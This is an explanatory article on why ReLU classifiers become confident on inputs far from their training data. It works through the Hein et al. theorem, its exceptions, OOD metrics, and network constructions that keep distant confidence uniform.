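# Can the overconfidence of ReLU networks far from their training data be eliminated, or only reduced?

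## What does it mean for a classifier to be overconfident far from its data?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a set of medical measurements, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which also give a probability for the class they choose. Such a network is overconfident far from its training data if it tends to give one class a probability near 100% when an input is unlike any example it learned from. The problem is worst in networks built from ReLU units, a very widely used component. A theorem published in 2019 shows that, under a mild condition, the confidence of these networks approaches 100% as almost any input is scaled up without limit.

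### From scores to confidence

The last layer of a classifier with K classes produces K raw scores, one per class, known as logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Suppose a network that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and birds gives one picture the logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Confidence is the largest class probability, so the network predicts "cat" with confidence 0.67. With K classes, confidence is always at least 1/K (a third in this case). It equals 1/K only when all the classes are equally probable, which is called uniform confidence.

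Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 0.67. Adding 100 to all three leaves the confidence unchanged, but multiplying them by ten raises it to 0.99995. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) attribute many unwarranted high confidences to the fast growth of the exponential function in softmax. They note that small additions to the logits can change the probabilities a great deal, and that softmax rarely gives the classes equal probabilities, even for an input that belongs to none of them.

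The logits come from layers of simple units. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) adds an offset to a weighted sum of its inputs to get a number s, then outputs max(0, s), which is s if s is positive and zero otherwise. A small ReLU network might take a single number x as input and have two hidden units, h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x). Its three logits could be 2h₁ − h₂ for class A, 2h₂ − h₁ for class B and a constant 1 for class C. The logits are then 2x, −x and 1 for positive x, and x, −2x and 1 for negative x. Each logit is a straight line on either side of zero, and the two pieces meet at zero.

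If all the training examples of this toy network lay between −1 and 1, its confidence would be at most 0.71 for any input in that range. But at x = 3, outside the range, the logits are 6, −3 and 1, and the confidence in class A is 0.993.

Real networks have millions of units and thousands of input numbers, but they have the same structure. The input space divides into finitely many convex pieces with flat sides, called linear regions, and within each region every logit is a single affine function of the input (a weighted sum plus a constant). This holds for any network with piecewise linear activations and a linear output layer, including those with convolutions, skip connections and max pooling. The term "ReLU network" therefore covers a large share of the image classifiers of the past decade.

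### Two kinds of overconfidence

In everyday use, a forecaster is overconfident if their stated probabilities are higher than the rate at which they are right. A forecaster whose probabilities match that rate is called calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each made with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. A network that is 90% confident but right 80% of the time is miscalibrated.

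Guo and colleagues compared a 5-layer network of a 1990s design with a newer 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The newer one was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Part of their explanation is that higher confidence keeps improving the training objective even after the network classifies nearly all the training examples correctly.

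Miscalibration of this kind concerns familiar inputs. Guo and colleagues assume that the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, and calibration is an average over that distribution, so inputs that never occur in it don't count. A perfectly calibrated classifier of cats, dogs and birds could therefore still give 99.9% to "cat" for a screen of static. There is also no accuracy for that confidence to match, because none of the three labels is right. Pictures of familiar classes under changed conditions, such as blur or rotation, fall between these cases and involve both problems. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) recounts an earlier comparison of methods, which found that accuracy and calibration both get worse as the test data drift away from the training data.

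### Unfamiliar inputs, near and far away

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not come from the distribution behind the training data. The category is broad. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on detecting such inputs, uses "near-OOD" for images that differ from the training data only in showing a new class, and "far-OOD" for images whose general appearance has changed as well. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) benchmarks some 40 detection methods. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, such as birds and trucks, its near-OOD images are photographs of other objects, including bottles and apples. Its far-OOD images are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery.

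None of these is far away in the sense of the 2019 theorem, which concerns numerical distance. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, usually rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Any two such images are at most about 55 units apart in straight-line distance. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) uses random noise multiplied by 10,000 as its far-away inputs. A noise input with 3,072 numbers then lies roughly 320,000 units from an all-black image, and a camera that delivers values between 0 and 1 could not produce it. Other kinds of data have no such limit. For example, a laboratory value entered in the wrong unit can be off by a factor of a thousand.

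So "far-OOD" in the benchmark literature and "far-away" here are different things, and a house number counts as the one without being the other.

### How researchers measure the problem

Three figures recur in the experiments.

The mean maximal confidence, or MMC, is the average confidence over a set of test inputs. If a network gives three OOD inputs confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, its MMC on them is 0.6. On OOD inputs a lower MMC is better, and the lowest possible value is 1/K.

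AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores as more familiar than a randomly chosen OOD input, so random scoring gives 50%. For example, suppose the score is confidence, and three familiar inputs score 0.99, 0.90 and 0.70 while two OOD inputs score 0.95 and 0.60. The familiar input scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 67%.

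FPR95 is the false positive rate at a single threshold, the one that gives a 95% true positive rate. This threshold accepts 95 of every 100 familiar inputs. If it also accepts 30 of every 100 OOD inputs, the FPR95 is 30%.

These figures can diverge widely on the same network. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018), the paper that contains the theorem, reports results for an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on photographs of house numbers. The network's MMC was 0.949 on the CIFAR-10 test images and 0.800 on the house numbers, where the ideal was 0.1. The AUROC was a respectable 85%, but the FPR95 was 78%, so a threshold lenient enough to accept nearly all the CIFAR-10 images also accepted most of the house numbers.

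A classifier can be highly confident on unfamiliar inputs and still rank them below familiar ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a handwritten-digit classifier that used a smooth relative of ReLU. Its average confidence on the noise was 91%, but the AUROC was 90% because real digits usually scored even higher. A well-chosen threshold can therefore separate much of the noise from the digits, even though the probabilities are absurd if read literally. Thresholds fail once OOD inputs reach a confidence of practically 1, because familiar inputs can't score much higher. When Hein and colleagues deliberately altered noise images to raise the CIFAR-10 network's confidence, the MMC rose to 1.000 and the AUROC dropped to 3.5%, far below chance.

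### Fooling images and the minimal requirement

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) reported this overconfidence in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, before the theorem was proved. To make what they called "fooling images", they started from random pictures, altered them at random, and kept an alteration whenever it raised the network's probability for some class. Within 50 rounds, a digit classifier gave at least 99.99% confidence to pictures that no person would read as digits.

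A network trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 rounds the median confidence was only about 22%, although confidence exceeded 99% for 45 classes. With regular patterns, the median reached 88% after only 5,000 rounds.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried retraining the networks with the fooling images in an extra class. Repeating this 15 times did not improve the digit classifier, and each retrained network had new fooling images. For the ImageNet network, median confidence on fooling images fell from 88% to 12%. They suspected the results differed because the patterns are easier to tell apart from natural photographs than from digits.

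Their leading hypothesis is that the effect arises because a classifier learns boundaries between classes, and the region on one side of a boundary can be vastly larger than the part the training examples occupy. An image deep inside that region, far from any boundary, can get high confidence however little it resembles the examples. Fooling images had to be searched for, though, and their pixel values stayed within the normal range. The theorem concerns inputs outside any such range, where moving far enough in almost any direction produces high confidence.

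Hein and colleagues propose that a classifier should not make high-confidence predictions far from its training data, and they consider this "a minimal requirement for any classifier". The requirement matters in practice because many systems use a classifier's confidence to decide whether to act on its prediction. Guo and colleagues give the examples of a self-driving car, which should rely more on its other sensors for braking when its obstacle-detection network is unsure, and a diagnosis system, which should pass uncertain cases to a doctor.

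Suppose a hospital has a doctor review every scan with a confidence score below 0.9 and lets the software report the rest by itself. A scan from a faulty machine would reach the doctor if it scored 0.6, but at 0.999 the software would report it, and nothing in the output would distinguish it from an easy case. *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) describes the same risk in food sorting, where a confident mistake can let foreign material through as good product.

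### Three things "eliminated" could mean

The requirement leaves open how low the confidence has to be, and on which inputs. At least three aims are in circulation:

- (a) As an input moves away without limit, the confidence in each of the original classes tends to a value below 1.
- (b) As an input moves away without limit, the confidence falls to 1/K, an even split over the classes.
- (c) The confidence is low on the OOD inputs that a system meets in practice.

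Rashid and colleagues define the failure as a class probability that tends to exactly 1, so a method that meets aim (a) passes their test. Hein and colleagues close by wishing for networks whose confidence far from the data is provably uniform, which is aim (b). With ten classes, a limit of 0.95 satisfies (a), but at the hospital's threshold of 0.9 every sufficiently distant input would still bypass the doctor. Aim (b) requires a limit of 0.1, which would send all those inputs to the doctor.

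A limit at infinity cannot settle aim (c), because the inputs in question lie at ordinary distances. Whether the confidence on them is low enough depends on the application and on which unfamiliar things turn up, so it has to be measured. The measurements so far are discouraging. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 photographs from ImageNet's own validation set that show none of its 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled "electric ray". Every combination of classifier and detection method they tried had an FPR95 of at least 51% on these photographs.

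A method that works at one distance may fail at the other. Among the methods that Rashid and colleagues compared on CIFAR-10, one rejected all the far-away noise but had an FPR95 of 38% on a mixture of more ordinary OOD images. Another had an FPR95 of 12% on the ordinary images but accepted all the noise. Both could fairly be described as dealing with overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs, but in almost unrelated senses. "Eliminated" can mean (a), (b) or (c), and a proof or experiment that establishes one may not establish the others.

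## Why does a ReLU network become certain as inputs move away?

Aims (a) and (b) concern the limit as an input moves away, and an ordinary ReLU network meets neither. Hein and colleagues prove this by showing that, far enough out along any straight path from the origin, the network reduces to a single affine function. The gaps between its logits then grow in proportion to the distance, so the softmax probability of the top class approaches 1.

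### Fixing the pattern of active units

A ReLU unit is on when it outputs its weighted sum and off when it outputs zero. Either way, its output is an affine function of its inputs. While every unit stays in the same state, the whole network is a chain of affine functions, so it is affine too.

Take a network with two hidden layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector of offsets b. With the states fixed, the ReLUs of a layer act like a diagonal matrix Σ, which has a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. The logits are then

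f(x) = W₃Σ₂(W₂Σ₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

Multiplying out gives f(x) = Vx + a, where V = W₃Σ₂W₂Σ₁W₁ and a is the sum of the terms that contain offsets. More layers only make the product longer. V has one row per class, and the row v_k lists how fast the logit of class k changes with each number in the input.

For positive x, the toy network of the previous section has its first unit on and its second off. Its logits are 2x, −x and 1, so the rows of V are 2, −1 and 0, and a is (0, 0, 1). For negative x, the first unit is off and the second is on, and the rows of V become 1, −2 and 0.

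Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, write the pattern as a "sign sequence", a list with one sign per hidden unit. Inputs with the same sequence form one linear region. Each hidden unit contributes one linear inequality, so a region is the overlap of one half-space per hidden unit. The region is therefore convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

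The number of regions is also finite, because N units have at most 2^N on/off patterns. Most of these patterns never occur. Gaines and Bi counted 2,517 regions for a single layer of 16 units with four inputs, out of 65,536 conceivable patterns. A network with five inputs and four layers of 16 units had about 5 million regions.

*Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units*, by Arora, Basu and colleagues (2016), proves the converse, that ReLU networks can compute every continuous piecewise linear function with finitely many pieces. A statement about ReLU networks in general is therefore a statement about all such functions.

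### Why a ray ends in one region

As a factor α grows, the point αx travels along a ray that starts at the origin and passes through the input x. Hein and colleagues show in Lemma 3.1 that for any x there is a factor α₀ > 0 beyond which αx stays in a single linear region.

A ray meets a convex region in one unbroken stretch, so it cannot re-enter a region it has left. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray can change regions only finitely many times. After the last change, it stays in a region that extends to infinity, called an outer region.

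The argument depends on the regions being finite in number and convex. With infinitely many regions, the ray could keep entering new ones, as it would for a function that zigzags forever. If the regions were not convex, the ray could alternate between two of them without end.

The lemma does not specify how large α₀ is, and outer regions can begin inside the training data. In the last layers of two trained image classifiers, where the input was 5 or 10 numbers, Gaines and Bi found that regions containing training examples were unbounded more often than regions overall. In a network that predicted house prices, they were unbounded less often. Gaines and Bi suggest that a classifier may concentrate its bends between the classes, where it has to draw boundaries, and leave many of the examples in the outer regions. A region can extend to infinity in one direction only, so a ray through an example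 in an outer region may still leave that region.

### From a growing gap to certainty

Once the ray has reached its outer region, the logit of class k at αx is αm_k + a_k. Here m_k is the product v_k·x, the sum of the inputs weighted by the entries of row v_k. It is the slope of that logit along the ray. Suppose class k has the largest slope. Its lead over another class l is

α(m_k − m_l) + (a_k − a_l)

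The second term is constant and the first grows without limit, so class k overtakes every rival, whatever head start the rival had. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(z_k) gives the probability of class k in terms of these leads:

p_k = 1 / (1 + the sum over all other classes of exp(−lead))

As the leads grow, every exponential shrinks to zero and p_k tends to 1.

Suppose a two-class network with a single input x has its last bend at x = 0, and for positive x its logits are 0.3x + 1 for class A and 0.1x + 2 for class B. A's logit minus B's is then 0.2x − 1.

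| x | Logit of A | Logit of B | Lead of A | Predicted class | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 | B | 0.73 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | tie | 0.50 |
| 10 | 4 | 3 | 1 | A | 0.73 |
| 30 | 10 | 5 | 5 | A | 0.993 |
| 100 | 31 | 12 | 19 | A | 0.999999994 |

In single precision, the last value rounds to exactly 1. Confidence first falls between x = 0 and x = 5, because A is still below B and the gap is shrinking, but the theorem concerns only the limit as x grows.

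The same formula gives the distance at which a particular confidence sets in. With two classes, the confidence is at least 1 − ε when the lead is at least ln((1 − ε)/ε). Solving for the scale factor gives

α ≥ (ln((1 − ε)/ε) + a_l − a_k) / (m_k − m_l)

provided α is also at least α₀. In the example the difference in slopes is 0.2, so the confidence reaches 99% at x = 28 and 99.9% at x = 39.5. Each further nine costs only about 11.5 more units. With a difference in slopes of 0.002 instead of 0.2, the 99% mark would lie a hundred times farther out, near x = 2,800. With K classes, a lead of ln((K − 1)(1 − ε)/ε) over every rival is enough. For ten classes and 99%, that is a lead of 6.8.

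The theorem does not specify how much an input must be scaled up before a trained network becomes confident. Hein and colleagues measured this in four image classifiers trained in the usual way and found that the median factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence ranged from 1.5 to 28.

Rashid and colleagues prove the converse, that if the probability of a class tends to 1 along a ray, its lead over every other class must grow without limit. A softmax classifier that meets aim (a) must therefore keep each original class's lead over at least one other class from growing without limit.

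### The theorem and its exceptions

Theorem 3.1 combines these steps. Suppose a ReLU network has the form Vx + a on each of its linear regions, where V and a depend on the region, and no V has two identical rows. Then for almost any input x and any ε > 0, there is a factor α > 0 and a class k such that the softmax probability of k at αx is at least 1 − ε. The probability of k at αx tends to 1 as α tends to infinity.

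The winning class depends on the direction. In the toy network, it is A for every positive x and B for every negative x. Class C can win only near zero because its logit is constant.

"Almost any x" excludes ties, where two classes share the largest slope along a ray. In a tie, the gap between the two logits never grows and the confidence settles below 1. Suppose the input has two dimensions, there are two classes, the rows of V are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the offsets are equal. Along the ray through (1, 1), both logits grow at the same rate, so the confidence is 0.5 at every α. Such ties require x to lie exactly on one of finitely many flat surfaces. These have zero volume, so an input drawn from a continuous distribution has zero probability of landing on one. Any tilt away from the ray through (1, 1) breaks the tie, and along the ray through (1, 0.99) the confidence reaches 99% at α = 460.

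These exceptional rays run parallel to a boundary between two classes. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) plotted how sensitive a small network's uncertainty was to its input. They found large open areas on either side of a boundary where the uncertainty hardly changed with the input, and strips of high sensitivity that followed the boundaries outward.

The condition on V also excludes ties in slope that cover a whole region. If two rows are identical, the logits of those two classes differ by the same constant throughout the region. If these are also the steepest two, every ray that ends in the region has a tie. With only two classes and a constant difference of 2, for example, the confidence stays at 0.88 however far the input moves within the region. In the extreme case, every unit of the last hidden layer is off in the region, so every row of V is zero and all the logits are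 constant.

Hein and colleagues call the theorem's condition very weak. They find it "hardly imaginable" that a normally trained network violates it, unless the network's output is constant anyway, but they do not prove this. They also point out that a violation in one region exempts only the points in that region. The proof needs less than the theorem assumes. It requires only that there be no tie for the largest slope in the outer regions.

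Ulmer and Cinà give a little evidence on a related condition, that V contains no zero entries. On a toy dataset with two inputs, about 6.3% of the points they plotted violated it, all in one outer region. A zero entry does not by itself produce a tie, but the example suggests that special structure in an outer region is possible. The next section discusses whether someone could build a network with identical rows on purpose.

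The theorem covers scaling all the inputs together, but a laboratory value in the wrong unit changes only one of them. Ulmer and Cinà prove a version for a single growing feature, and *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (Hoffmann and Klein, 2026) extends it to any group of features, such as time in a forecast from a fixed brain scan. The fixed features add a constant to each weighted sum in the first layer. Treating that constant as part of the sum's offset leaves a ReLU network whose only inputs are the growing features.

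The condition must then hold for this smaller network. If the rows of V are (1, 0) and (1, 1), they differ, but scaling only the first feature leaves the gap unchanged. Ulmer and Cinà rule out this case by requiring every entry in the growing feature's column of V to be different. Shifting the offsets also covers rays that start away from the origin, such as at a training example.

### Which layers the theorem covers

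The derivation used fully connected layers with plain ReLUs, but it works for any layer that is affine once the states are fixed. Convolutional layers are linear maps with shared weights, and average pooling is also linear. A residual or skip connection adds an earlier output to a later one, and the sum of two affine functions is affine. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative sums by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero, so Σ has that constant in place of a 0. Max pooling outputs the largest of several numbers, so it is linear as long as the same one stays largest.

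Whether normalisation limits a network's confidence depends on the type of layer. Batch normalisation rescales activations using averages from the training data. These averages are fixed after training, so the layer is affine, and Rashid and colleagues note that a network with such layers can still become arbitrarily confident. Layer normalisation divides by the spread of the current activations, which grows with the input. It is not piecewise affine, and it keeps everything after it bounded, as a later section explains.

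Smooth activations also fall outside the theorem. The most important is GELU, a rounded version of ReLU that is standard in transformers, the networks behind current language models. Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their results extend to GELU.

In *Exactness at Inference* (2026), Rocha, Dutra and colleagues fitted GELU networks with one hidden layer to the curve x² between −3 and 3, and 14 of 15 grew without bound in both directions. A single GELU unit grows on one side and flattens to zero on the other, but the networks grew on both sides because a network usually contains units that face each way. Two opposite GELU units are enough to produce a function that behaves like |x| far from zero.

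The result shows that a network's outputs can keep growing even when the activation function rounds off the ReLU's corner, as GELU does. In a classifier, softmax turns growing outputs into certainty when they grow at different rates. But these networks predicted a number, not a class, so the result does not prove that GELU classifiers become certain.

### What the architecture fixes and what training decides

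The theorem assumes nothing about the loss function, the training data or the network's accuracy. It applies to a network with random weights as well as to one with excellent test results, provided V meets the condition. The phrase "far away from the training data" in the paper's title is accurate only because a finite training set is bounded, so αx eventually lies far outside it as α grows.

Training determines the numbers in V and a, which class the network predicts in each direction, where the last bend lies and how quickly confidence rises. But in any network that meets the condition, confidence still approaches 1 as inputs move away, however the network is trained. Hein and colleagues conclude that the problem is "inherent" to the architecture and that only changing the architecture can resolve it.

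A second finding, often presented alongside this one, does depend on training. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020), Xu, Zhang and colleagues trained ReLU networks to predict a number, using curved functions as the targets. Along straight lines from the origin, the predictions became almost perfectly linear as soon as they left the range of the training data. A linear fit had an R² above 0.99 in every case (an R² of 1 is a perfect fit).

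They also prove that, for networks with one hidden layer trained with a squared loss, the slope along any direction approaches a constant, with an error of order 1/t at distance t. The proof assumes the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealisation in which the network is infinitely wide and gradient descent takes infinitely small steps. Training is then equivalent to kernel regression, so the trained network can be analysed exactly.

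Xu and colleagues stress that their result, which concerns how soon a network becomes linear, does not follow from the finite number of linear regions. Having finitely many regions guarantees only that a network becomes linear eventually, possibly at an enormous distance, and Lemma 3.1 does not establish how soon. The lemma also does not apply to infinitely wide networks, because they may have infinitely many regions.

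However, they prove nothing about softmax or confidence. The logits of a trained classifier plausibly also straighten out just beyond the data, in which case the growth towards certainty would begin there too. But classifiers normally train with a different loss, which the proof does not cover. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) extends the result to infinitely wide networks of any depth without layer normalisation, showing that some training sets lead to predictions that grow without bound. This result is also for networks that predict numbers rather than classes.

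Rocha and colleagues warn that people often overstate both results, and they make two corrections. First, the kernel argument is about the networks that gradient descent produces, whereas the linear-region argument is about the functions an architecture can express. Both lead to the same conclusion here, but evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other. Second, the theorem is about ReLU, and extending it to smooth activations needs separate evidence, such as their GELU measurement.

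Kang and colleagues found what seems to be the opposite pattern in networks with high-dimensional inputs, which they studied on eight datasets with unfamiliar test data. As the inputs became less familiar, the outputs tended towards a constant, roughly the best prediction one could make without looking at the input. For a classifier trained on K equally common classes, confidence would therefore fall towards 1/K.

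Rocha and colleagues accept both results and attribute the difference to the setting. Normalisation layers, for instance, keep activations bounded, and the theorem does not cover networks whose layers bound activations for every input. Even for a plain ReLU network, the two results can both hold, because inputs can become less familiar without growing without limit along a ray, as the theorem requires. In the worked example, confidence fell from 0.73 to 0.50 over the first five units, then rose to practically 1.

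## Does piecewise-linear output make the problem unsolvable?

The theorem can be read as proof that a ReLU network's overconfidence far from its data cannot be cured. Hein and colleagues see a change of architecture as the only remedy. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, write that the result holds for "almost all such networks" and draw the same conclusion. According to a July 2019 reading-group summary of the paper by Hein and colleagues, the piecewise linear output causes the problem, which "cannot be solved per se", only mitigated.

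Earlier in their paper, Hein and colleagues write more cautiously that it "looks like" nobody can prevent the overconfidence without modifying the architecture. The exception would be a network whose matrix V has identical rows in every outer region, and they call it "completely open" how to enforce this during training. Such networks exist and are easy to write down, but nothing in ordinary training favors them.

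### What piecewise linearity does force

Without the condition on V, ties for the largest slope along a ray are no longer rare, but the limit of every class probability is still easy to calculate. The probabilities of classes outside the tie tend to 0, and those of the tied classes tend to the softmax of their offsets a_k. For example, with slopes of 2, 2 and 0 and offsets of 1, 0 and 5, the probabilities tend to 0.73, 0.27 and 0.

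Piecewise linearity therefore forces the confidence along each ray to approach a limit, but that limit need not be 1. The limit is below 1, as aim (a) requires, exactly when at least two classes tie for the largest slope. It is an even split, as aim (b) requires, exactly when all K classes have equal slopes and equal offsets. Either aim holds on almost every ray only if the ties cover whole outer regions, which is the case of identical rows.

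### A flat tail by exact cancellation

The classifiers that follow are worked examples rather than published designs, though the function behind the first two is a standard one. It needs three ReLU units and a single input:

t(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − 2ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

| Range of x | First term | Second term | Third term | t(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 to 0 | x + 1 | 0 | 0 | x + 1 |
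| 0 to 1 | x + 1 | −2x | 0 | 1 − x |
| above 1 | x + 1 | −2x | x − 1 | 0 |

The graph is a triangle that peaks at x = 0 and is exactly zero outside the interval from −1 to 1. Mathematicians call this a hat function. *ReLU Deep Neural Networks and Linear Finite Elements* (He, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives the same three-unit formula for a hat of any width. Hats are the building blocks of the finite element method, which engineers use to solve differential equations numerically.

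A two-class network with logits 10t(x) for class A and 0 for class B has confidence 0.99995 at x = 0. Its confidence falls to exactly 0.5 at x = 1 and stays there for all larger x, and the same happens on the negative side. This is an ordinary ReLU network with a linear output layer and softmax, and it meets aim (b) perfectly. The theorem does not apply because both rows of V are zero in both outer regions.

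The network is fragile, however. For x above 1, all three units are on and their growth cancels only because 1 − 2 + 1 = 0. If the middle weight is −1.99 instead of −2, the logit of A becomes 0.1x in this region. The confidence then reaches 99% at about x = 46 and 99.9% at x = 69, and tends to 1 as x grows. With −2.01, the confidence in class B grows in the same way. The weights that satisfy such an equation exactly have zero volume among all possible weights, and rounding errors alone could break the equality.

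Below −1, by contrast, all three units are off, so t(x) is zero whatever their output weights are. A small change in the weights may move the point where the first unit comes on, but it cannot bring back growth on the far left.

### A flat tail by switching units off

A second hidden layer can give both tails this sturdiness. Consider

g(x) = ReLU(1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x))

The two inner units add up to |x|, so g(x) is 1 − |x| between −1 and 1 and zero elsewhere. This is the same function as t(x), computed by a different network. The outer unit's input is 1 − |x|, which is negative when |x| > 1 and keeps falling as |x| grows, so the unit outputs zero everywhere in that region.

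If each weight and offset inside the formula moves by up to 0.1, the sum for positive x becomes, in the worst case, 1.1 − 0.9(0.9x − 0.1), which reaches zero at x = 1.47. The interval is slightly wider, but the unit is still off everywhere beyond it. The flat tails now depend on inequalities (the inner weights must keep their signs) instead of an exact equation.

In mathematics, "almost all" usually means all but a set of zero volume. Meinke and Hein's statement is false if it uses the phrase in that sense about all possible settings of the weights, because the exceptions around g(x) fill a region of positive volume. It may still be right as a loose description of the networks people train.

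With logits 10g(x) + b_A and b_B, only the output biases determine the confidence once the outer unit is off. The confidence for every distant input is then 0.5 if the biases are equal, 0.525 if they differ by 0.1, and 0.993 if they differ by 5. A network with unequal biases therefore still achieves aim (a) but not aim (b), and if the difference is large enough, achieving aim (a) is worthless in practice.

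Rocha and colleagues suggest that a similar mechanism explains why the outputs of Kang and colleagues' networks drift towards a constant on unfamiliar inputs. They argue that, in high dimensions, a distant input can drive the features to a point where the network outputs little more than its bias.

### More than one input

With d inputs, the same idea gives

g(x) = ReLU(1 − |x₁| − |x₂| − … − |x_d|)

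where each |x_i| takes two ReLU units, as before. The region where g is positive is a diamond in two dimensions and an octahedron in three. An input the size of a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 numbers, needs 6,144 units in the first layer and one in the second.

This network also tolerates small changes to its weights. Along any direction of length 1, at least one coordinate is at least 1/√d in size, and the first-layer unit for that coordinate is on. If each first-layer unit's weight vector moves by less than 1/√d, that unit still turns on far enough along the direction. The sum inside the outer ReLU then falls without limit, as long as the second-layer weights stay negative. With 3,072 inputs, each weight vector can move by up to about 0.018. Changes to the offsets only move the edge of the region.

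With two or more inputs, a network with a single hidden layer cannot have an output that is zero outside a bounded region unless it is zero everywhere. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) contains a short proof. With two inputs, each unit bends along an infinite straight line. Suppose the network's output were zero outside some bounded region. Far out on one unit's line, beyond that region, there is a small disc that no other line crosses. Within the disc, the output is an affine function plus one bent term, and the sum can be zero throughout only if the bent term's weight is zero. The same holds for every unit, so the output is zero everywhere. He and colleagues prove the same limit by a similar route. In one dimension the "line" is a single point, so the argument doesn't apply and t(x) is possible.

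A network with one hidden layer can still meet the aims along almost every ray. Suppose the logits are 10t(x₁) and 0, so that x₂ has no effect. Any ray from the origin that is not vertical leaves the strip where x₁ is between −1 and 1, and its confidence then falls to 0.5 and stays there. But the point (0, 1,000,000) is in the strip and has a confidence of 0.99995. Low confidence in the limit along almost every ray is therefore a weaker guarantee than the diamond provides, which is low confidence at every distant point.

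Width matters as well as depth. Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder (2018) prove in *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* that if no layer has more units than the network has inputs, every connected piece of every class's decision region is unbounded, so no class can be confined to a neighbourhood of its examples. One extra unit is enough to avoid this. The first layer needs only d + 1 units, rather than 2d, if their weight vectors point to the corners of a regular simplex (a triangle in two dimensions), because every direction then activates at least one of them.

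ReLU networks can represent much more elaborate shapes than a diamond. Arora and colleagues prove that ⌈log₂(d + 1)⌉ hidden layers are enough to represent any continuous piecewise linear function of d inputs, including any that is zero outside a bounded region. For 3,072 inputs, that is 12 layers. *Better Neural Network Expressivity* (Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues, 2025) lowers the bound to ⌈log₃(d − 1)⌉ + 1, or 9 layers.

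Some ways of building these functions are fragile, though. Arora and colleagues write a function as a sum of terms, each of which is plus or minus the maximum of several affine functions. These maxima grow without bound, so the sum can vanish far away only if they cancel, as in t(x). A small change in one output weight then brings the growth back.

In *Triangulating PL functions and the existence of efficient ReLU DNNs*, Calegari (2025) proves that any piecewise linear function that vanishes outside a bounded region is a sum of terms of the form max(0, min(g₁, g₂, …)), where each g is affine. A function made of n simplices needs at most 2n such terms. Each term ends in a ReLU that is off outside a bounded polyhedron, as in the diamond, and small weight changes do not turn it back on. So every such function can be represented by a network that is robust to small weight changes, although Calegari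 studies the network's size, not its robustness.

### Adding a switch to a trained classifier

A bump at the origin is not much of a classifier. But a similar switch can go on top of any ReLU classifier without changing what it does near its data. Let f_k(x) be the original logits, and choose R so that the region where |x₁| + … + |x_d| is at most R contains all the training inputs. Define

s(x) = ReLU(|x₁| + … + |x_d| − R)

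which is zero inside the region and grows outside it. The new logits are

z_k(x) = ReLU(f_k(x) + C − M·s(x))

The constant C is large enough to keep f_k(x) + C from going negative inside the region. There, the new logits are simply the old ones plus C, and softmax ignores a constant added to every logit. Outside, the old logits can rise only so fast. Let L be the largest entry of V, in absolute value, over all linear regions. If M is greater than L, the subtracted term eventually wins, every z_k becomes zero, and the confidence is exactly 1/K. This happens no later than

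|x₁| + … + |x_d| = R + (F + C)/(M − L)

where F is the largest original logit inside the region.

The toy network from the first section has logits 2x, −x and 1 for positive x, and its training examples lie between −1 and 1. With R = 1, C = 1 and M = 4, the switch changes the network's confidence as follows.

| x | Original confidence | Confidence with the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
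| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.993 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.999999994 | 0.33 |

In between, the confidence never exceeds that of the original network, because subtracting the same term from every logit leaves the gaps between logits unchanged, and cutting the logits off at zero cannot widen them.

Constructions of this kind are fairly ordinary. *Do ReLU Networks Have An Edge When Approximating Compactly-Supported Functions?* (2022) includes a piecewise linear "mask" that matches the region where the target function is nonzero. The mask uses repeated pooling to combine small ReLU networks, one for each coordinate.

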